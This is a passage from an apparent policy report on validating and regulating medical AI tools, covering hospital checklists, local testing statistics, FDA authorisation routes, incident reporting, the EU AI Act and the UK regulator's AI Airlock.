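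URAC's marketing goes further, with *Health Care AI* offering developers "third-party validation of safety and trustworthiness" and faster sales to hospitals. URAC says its developer standards cover performance as well as oversight, so a review may include the developer's test results. But its public descriptions focus on how organisations manage AI and don't mention a test that each product must pass. A hospital that sees the seal in a brochure should ask the developer which product URAC examined, what performance data the reviewers saw and whether anyone outside the developer's company has checked that data.

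A hospital with an excellent governance committee can still approve an unsafe tool, such as a chatbot that misses heart attacks. The committee would be most useful afterwards, when somebody has to notice the missed cases, switch the chatbot off and tell the vendor. Neither the Joint Commission nor URAC seems to have published evidence that certified organisations have fewer AI-related injuries or errors than others. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that in a 2026 American Medical Association survey, 88% of doctors called robust safety validation important for wider adoption.

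### What a pass is worth

A hospital needs to know more than whether a tool passed a checklist. Suppose vendors offer 100 tools, 20 of them unsafe. Checklist A passes 90% of the safe tools and 60% of the unsafe ones, while checklist B passes 90% of both.

| | Safe tools that pass | Unsafe tools that pass | Total passes | Unsafe share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
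| Checklist A | 72 | 12 | 84 | 14% |
| Checklist B | 72 | 18 | 90 | 20% |

Checklist A is useful but weak, since about one in seven of the tools that pass it are unsafe. Checklist B is useless, because a tool that passes it is exactly as likely to be unsafe as one chosen at random. It also rejects eight safe tools.

The two checklists look much the same, since both pass most tools and reject some, and experts may have approved every item on both. Without validation, the hospital does not know which kind it has.

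A single hospital won't quickly learn from experience which checklist is better. If it bought 50 tools that had passed checklist A, it would expect about seven to be unsafe, compared with about ten for checklist B, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. It would also have to recognise every unsafe tool. Many hospitals would need to combine their records to tell the checklists apart.

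Local validation can reduce the risk much more. Suppose that the hospital's own test passes 90% of safe tools and only 20% of unsafe ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the checklist's. The unsafe share among tools that pass both is

- with checklist A, 2.4 / (64.8 + 2.4) ≈ 3.6%
- with checklist B, 3.6 / (64.8 + 3.6) ≈ 5.3%

With the local test alone, the share would also be 5.3%, so checklist B still adds nothing. The real pass rates of both local tests and checklists are unknown, and a careless local test could be as uninformative as checklist B. But a local test at least checks the tool's output for the patients who will depend on it.

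### The cost for small hospitals

About half of the hospitals in the study by Everson and colleagues had fewer than 100 beds. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) argue that a small community hospital is likely to buy a ready-made product and trust the vendor, because it may lack the budget and expertise for an independent risk analysis. They write that the advice from Joint Commission and CHAI "may be aspirational" for many hospitals.

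Small hospitals also have too few patients to test a sepsis model quickly. In the Michigan data, about 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis. At that rate, a hospital would need about 1,500 admissions to collect 100 cases. This would take 18 months at a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year, and the vendor might have changed the model by then. Even with 100 cases, the hospital's estimate of the share of sepsis cases the model catches would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

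Palmieri and colleagues also question whether thousands of hospitals should repeat the same work. Hospitals can rely on state licensing instead of testing every new doctor's competence from the beginning, but no equivalent agency exists for AI. Regulators review only some of the AI tools that hospitals buy.

CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories that would each test tools on behalf of many hospitals. The Biden administration supported this approach, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics worry that CHAI, which has many industry members, could act as an unofficial regulator and protect the largest vendors. Public funding or independent control of the laboratories would reduce this risk, but someone would have to pay for it.

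Bielick and colleagues suggest that similar hospitals pool their validation data, which would help most with rare conditions. Ten small hospitals could collect 100 sepsis cases in about two months instead of 18. They would have to agree on what counts as sepsis and what counts as a missed case. They should also report each hospital's results separately where there are enough cases, because the tool could fail at one hospital even if the average is good.

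Bielick and colleagues also want vendors to supply ready-made tools for local validation. Small hospitals would then not need to hire a data scientist, but a vendor could choose measures that make its product look better than it is. The hospital's own clinicians should therefore decide what counts as a serious error and review a random sample of cases, including some that the vendor's software marked as correct.

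Bielick and colleagues ask whether hospitals that can't evaluate AI safely should use it at all. For a chatbot that advises patients without supervision, the answer may well be no. But some small hospitals have few alternatives. Walders gives the example of a clinic in Oklahoma that gets an AI ultrasound machine because it needs ultrasound. Refusing the machine would protect patients from its mistakes but deny them the scans.

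Hospitals could keep the cost down by sharing tests whose results don't depend on the hospital. For example, a laboratory could check once whether a chatbot can identify stroke symptoms and dangerous drug combinations. Each hospital would then test only what varies, such as the way its patients write, the format of its records and whether staff respond to the chatbot's warnings. The laboratory's test would itself be an evaluation framework, so it would need validation too.

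### The case for an imperfect checklist

Supporters of checklists can reasonably say that even an unvalidated one is better than an informal conversation with a salesperson. It prompts the hospital to ask which patients the vendor tested the tool on, what the tool does badly and who will deal with errors. A vendor that has never tested its chatbot on messages from older patients may have to admit it, and the hospital can then run that test itself or decide not to use the chatbot for those patients.

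A checklist may also have legal value. When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the Joint Commission had not made its AI advice a condition of ordinary accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. But Palmieri and colleagues expect courts to consider the advice when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care. A doctor who is sued could also cite the advice to argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the tool. Hospitals therefore have a reason to complete the checklist whether or not it makes patients safer.

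This incentive could do harm if paperwork replaces testing. A committee that spends 40 hours on a form has less time to read the chatbot's replies, and the completed form may persuade it that nobody needs to read them. The disclosure argument supports using a checklist to decide what to test, and it is strongest when the committee records the vendor's answers instead of a total score. For example, if the vendor reports no tests on patients who take blood thinners, the nurses can test questions about missed doses first.

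## How regulators and standards bodies use evaluation frameworks

A regulator needs more from an evaluation framework than a hospital does, because it decides whether a company may sell a product, and the company can challenge that decision in court. A hospital can use an imperfect checklist if it is only deciding what to test next.

Suppose a regulator refused to authorise the chatbot from the opening example because it scored 79% on a benchmark with a pass mark of 80%. The vendor's lawyers would ask why the mark is 80%, which use of the chatbot the score is meant to cover, and whether the chatbot would score 79% again. With 200 questions, the margin of error is nearly six points, so a different set of questions might well produce a pass. To defend its decision, the regulator would need a framework that states its intended use, a threshold it can justify, and results that another laboratory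 can repeat.

Few published frameworks supply all of these. MedQA gives fairly repeatable scores, but its questions come from exams for doctors rather than from tasks a chatbot might be used for. IMPACT does not link its scores to patients' outcomes, so nobody can say what score is safe enough. HealthBench's judge agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other, but that agreement is too loose to settle a dispute over one point.

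A company that fails a regulator's test can reasonably demand to see the questions, but a regulator that releases them has to replace them and show that each new set is as hard as the last.

### How the FDA authorises AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has mostly avoided these problems because it authorises each medical device for a stated use instead of relying on a general test of AI safety. It regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease.

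In the US, most AI medical devices take the 510(k) route. The company picks a similar device already on the market, called the predicate, and shows that its own product is "substantially equivalent". It has to submit some test results but usually doesn't need a trial with patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the predicate may itself have weak evidence, so a gap in evidence can pass from one generation of devices to the next. A company with a new kind of device can use the De Novo route, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which is based on clinical evidence.

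Much of the software that hospitals buy falls outside this system. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts administrative tools. It also exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided those professionals can review the reasons for the advice themselves. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee*. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, a glucose sensor company, added a generative AI feature that gives wellness advice and said it did not need to submit the feature for review.

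Epic supplied its sepsis model to hospitals without FDA authorisation. Abulibdeh and colleagues use the model to illustrate the danger of authorising devices on thin evidence, but its failure in Michigan better illustrates a gap in what the FDA reviews.

The exemption for professional advice doesn't cover a chatbot that advises patients directly, so the chatbot in the hospital's brochure could well count as a device. It would have no predicate of its own kind, because none of the more than 1,500 devices with an AI component that the FDA had authorised by September 2026 used generative AI. The FDA had given a handful of generative tools "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but doesn't authorise a sale. General chatbots such as ChatGPT don't currently fall under its review, although more than 40 million people a day used ChatGPT for health information, according to an OpenAI analysis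 cited in ECRI's *Misuse of AI Chatbots Tops Annual List of Health Technology Hazards*.

### How many authorised devices lack clinical evidence

Of 521 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2022, 226 (43%) lacked clinical validation data, according to MedTech Dive's report on University of North Carolina research published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. Bielick and colleagues take their figure from the same research but give the share without clinical validation as 57%, which is the share that had such data.

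The 43% are devices for which the researchers found no published data. Companies may have tested some of them and shown the FDA results that they never made public. A hospital can't use unpublished results, but if they exist, it can ask the vendor for them.

Other reviews have used different definitions and reached very different figures:

| Devices reviewed | What was missing | Share of devices |
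|---|---|---|
| 521, authorised 1995–2022 | Published clinical validation data | 43% |
| 903, authorised up to August 2024 | Any clinical performance study | 24% |
| 1,357, authorised up to December 2025 | A linked trial in the public register | 97.5% |
| The same 1,357 | A linked trial focused on patients' health | 99.8% |

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, the source of the figure for the 903 devices, adds that 44% "had studies that were not reported publicly". The 44% more likely counts every device without a publicly reported study, including the 24% that had no study. If so, about a quarter of the devices had no evidence, and the public record doesn't show whether another fifth did.

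The last two rows come from Abulibdeh and colleagues, who linked 34 devices to registered trials. In 28 of those trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Three trials mainly measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Radiology accounted for 1,059 devices but only three of the trials.

These counts probably exaggerate the gap. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through the registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials that companies didn't mention there, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They acknowledge this, and that they did not compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, which may be no better tested. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the FDA's public list of AI devices is incomplete.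 But even if the team missed nine out of ten trials that measured patients' health, about 98% of the devices would still have no such trial.

There is some evidence that validation before authorisation matters. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that devices authorised without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. This comparison resembles a test of predictive validity, but companies that run clinical studies may also write better software, and a recall shows only that somebody noticed a fault, which may not have hurt anyone. The comparison also supports clinical testing in general and can't show which framework to use.

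### An exam for generative AI

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) states that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly with old data or static benchmarks, and that such methods "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA asked hospitals and companies which measures they use after deployment, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance falls.

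In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A generative system has too many possible inputs and outputs to test one by one, so officials suggested a "competency-based" assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, through exams, supervision and public reporting. A company would first run its product through benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical conditions. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that the company would have to test the finished device, not just the general model underneath.

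The comparison with doctors is risky, since Alaa and colleagues saw no compelling reason to assume that exams work for language models as they do for doctors. This makes the clinical step essential, because it could catch a product that does well on the benchmark but badly with patients. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, by the consultancy Innolitics, officials also recognise that public benchmarks may have leaked into training data.

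How much the clinical step would prove depends on details that the FDA has not settled. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the outcomes and sample sizes remain open. Suppose the agency wanted 95% confidence that a chatbot recognises at least 95% of emergencies. If the chatbot got every test case right, the number of cases n would have to satisfy

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 59. If it missed one, it would need 93 cases. To show that it recognises at least 99% of emergencies, it would need 299 cases without a miss. A company could manage any of these, but the agency has to choose the threshold before the test, and the choice depends on how many missed emergencies it will tolerate.

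The amount of evidence the FDA expects may vary with risk. Its discussion paper ranks software by what it does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. A chatbot that explains how to prepare for a blood test would rank low on both. One that tells a man with chest pain whether to call an ambulance would rank much higher. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that officials regard functions patients use directly as potentially riskier. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency does not specify how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring, or which generative tools count as devices.

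None of this is policy yet. The paper has 26 questions for the public and received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027. Covington's lawyers think formal guidance on generative AI could still be years away, because the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance years later.

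### Disclosure rules for health record software

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers decision support inside electronic health records, including some tools that the FDA doesn't review. The US health department finalized the rule in late 2023. Since January 2025, it has required companies with certified record systems to give users 31 standard items of information about the predictive tools they supply, such as the tool's intended use, the data behind it, how its developer tested it and whether anyone tested it elsewhere.

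This legally binding reporting guideline would help a committee discover that nobody had tested a sepsis model outside the developer's own data, but it sets no minimum accuracy.

In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of HTI-5, a broader deregulatory rule. A hospital would do better to require the same disclosures in its contracts than to count on the federal rule.

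### Whether incident reports could validate a framework

ECRI, a non-profit that investigates patient safety, is trying to collect evidence from actual use. Its Problem Reporting Network has taken reports about medical devices since 1972, and in August 2026 ECRI extended it to cover errors by AI tools. Staff can report a problem confidentially and for free. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate it, tell the person who reported it what they found, and warn hospitals, manufacturers and regulators if they find a wider hazard.

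ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% (about 11 people) reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and selective to give a national rate. Another 35% did not know whether they had encountered a wrong output, which may be more worrying because people can't report errors they haven't recognised.

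*ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that ECRI is also working with the FDA, under a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, and is looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract in November without giving its timetable or value. The result will be another evaluation framework, but the hospitals could supply the outcome data that most frameworks lack.

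To validate an existing framework with such data, researchers would need to compare each chatbot's score with its rate of harmful errors. Voluntary reports alone can't supply that rate, because they rarely include the number of conversations and staff leave many events unreported. TechTarget cites federal inspector general data showing that about half of patient safety events go unreported.

If every hospital missed the same half, the ranking of products would still be right. The trouble is that reporting rates vary:

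| | Harmful errors per 100,000 conversations | Share that staff report | Reports received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Chatbot B | 20 | 50% | 10 |

In this invented case, chatbot B is twice as safe but has more than twice as many reports. A framework that correctly scored B higher would look wrong when compared with those reports. Hospitals could correct for this by having clinicians read a random sample of each chatbot's conversations to see how many errors staff miss.

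Error reports can show what a framework leaves out, even when they can't be used to calculate error rates. If a quarter of the reported errors involve drug doses and the framework has no items about doses, its developers have found a gap that a panel of experts overlooked. Finding such gaps requires only an honest description of each error, so this may be the first benefit researchers get from ECRI's network.

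### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than the American rules because it imposes general duties on "high-risk" AI. In medicine, this category includes emergency triage systems and AI in medical devices that already need an outside assessment. In education, it includes systems that decide admissions, mark students' work or watch for cheating. In law, it includes tools that help judges research and apply the law, but generally not the research tools law firms use.

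The EU AI Act will require companies that sell high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of their data, keep logs, write technical documentation and instructions, and make human oversight possible. The systems must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act gives no figures for these. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

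In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards, which are meant to fill in the details. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference, a company that follows it gets a legal presumption that its system meets the duties the standard covers. A company may demonstrate compliance another way, but few will want to, because that means more work and more legal risk.

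A test written into such a standard would therefore become very influential, whether or not anyone had validated it. So far, the committees have concentrated on how companies should organise their work. They missed their original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they released the first draft written specifically for the Act, on quality management systems, for public comment. Such a standard can require a company to have a testing procedure without specifying what its chatbot must get right.

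The lack of standards was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing a delay. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amended Act postpones the high-risk duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as marking exams, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

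European medical device law still applies in the meantime, and it has already allowed a language model onto the market. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* identifies Prof Valmed, a tool that helps doctors search clinical guidelines, as the first language model certified as a medical device, in 2025. The EU did not yet have a common standard for testing such products.

### Britain's medicines regulator

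The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is still deciding what its rules for AI should be. Since 2024 it has run the AI Airlock, a programme in which its staff work with companies and the health service on products that do not fit existing rules well. The companies gather evidence under supervision, and the agency learns which tests are practical. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

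RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that officials from the two agencies discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026. A shared approach would save companies from testing everything twice, but any mistake in the chosen test would affect both countries.

The Airlock has an advantage over a panel vote because regulators see a test fail before they require it. But it involves a few products whose makers applied to take part, so it can't show whether scores on any framework predict harm across the market.

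### Adopting a framework early or waiting

If regulators adopt one of the existing frameworks now and plan to improve it later, vendors could tune their products to it, hospitals could take a pass as proof of safety, and companies could cite the pass in court. Replacing the framework could then take years, given how long the European committees have needed to write their first standards.

The case against relying on benchmarks comes mainly from researchers. Bielick and colleagues argue that even a benchmark whose scores match outside outcomes can't replace evaluating a system where people will use it. Businesses and hospitals worry more about cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports ranking products by risk, but warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful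 tools and discourage investment. The American Hospital Association wrote its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations. The association wants AI devices monitored after sale, but MedTech Dive reports that hospitals and medical groups consider this the manufacturers' job. It also wants any new standards to leave out administrative tools and exempt decision support, according to 24x7.

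Waiting also carries risks, because hospitals and patients are already using these tools. The consumer group Public Citizen told the FDA in 2024 that the risk of harm would rise substantially without stricter oversight. Some companies want rules too. Sharif Vakili, whose company UpDoc sells an AI system that follows up with patients between visits, told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face either a patchwork of rules or a backlash after somebody behaves badly. Others are staying with products that don't need authorisation until the agency explains what it wants, and Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said no one really wants to be the test case.

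Several proposals fall between the two positions. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for close monitoring afterwards. Its TEMPO pilot already does something similar by exempting companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

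Abulibdeh and colleagues propose testing devices in stages, as with drugs. A company would test a device on varied existing data before authorisation, then on at least 500 patients in ordinary care around the time of authorisation, and finally on at least 2,000 patients in a trial that measures their health. The stages are sensible, but 2,000 patients may be too few. By the rule of thumb used earlier for school trials, detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4% would require about 6,900 patients in each group.

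Allowing provisional use while requiring outcome data seems the most promising of these options, because it could also test the framework. A regulator could require every vendor to publish its score on a common benchmark, without setting a pass mark, and to report errors found in a random sample of real conversations. Researchers would need about 29 products to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between scores and error rates. No single hospital or vendor has that many, but a regulator can require them all to report in the same format.

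The weak point of provisional authorisation is enforcement, because once a product is on sale, its maker has little reason to hurry with a study that might force it off the market. Hospitals that depend on the product may not want to lose it either. A provisional authorisation would therefore need to lapse on a set date unless the company has delivered the data. The benchmark should have an end date too, so that the regulator drops it if its scores turn out to be unrelated to errors.
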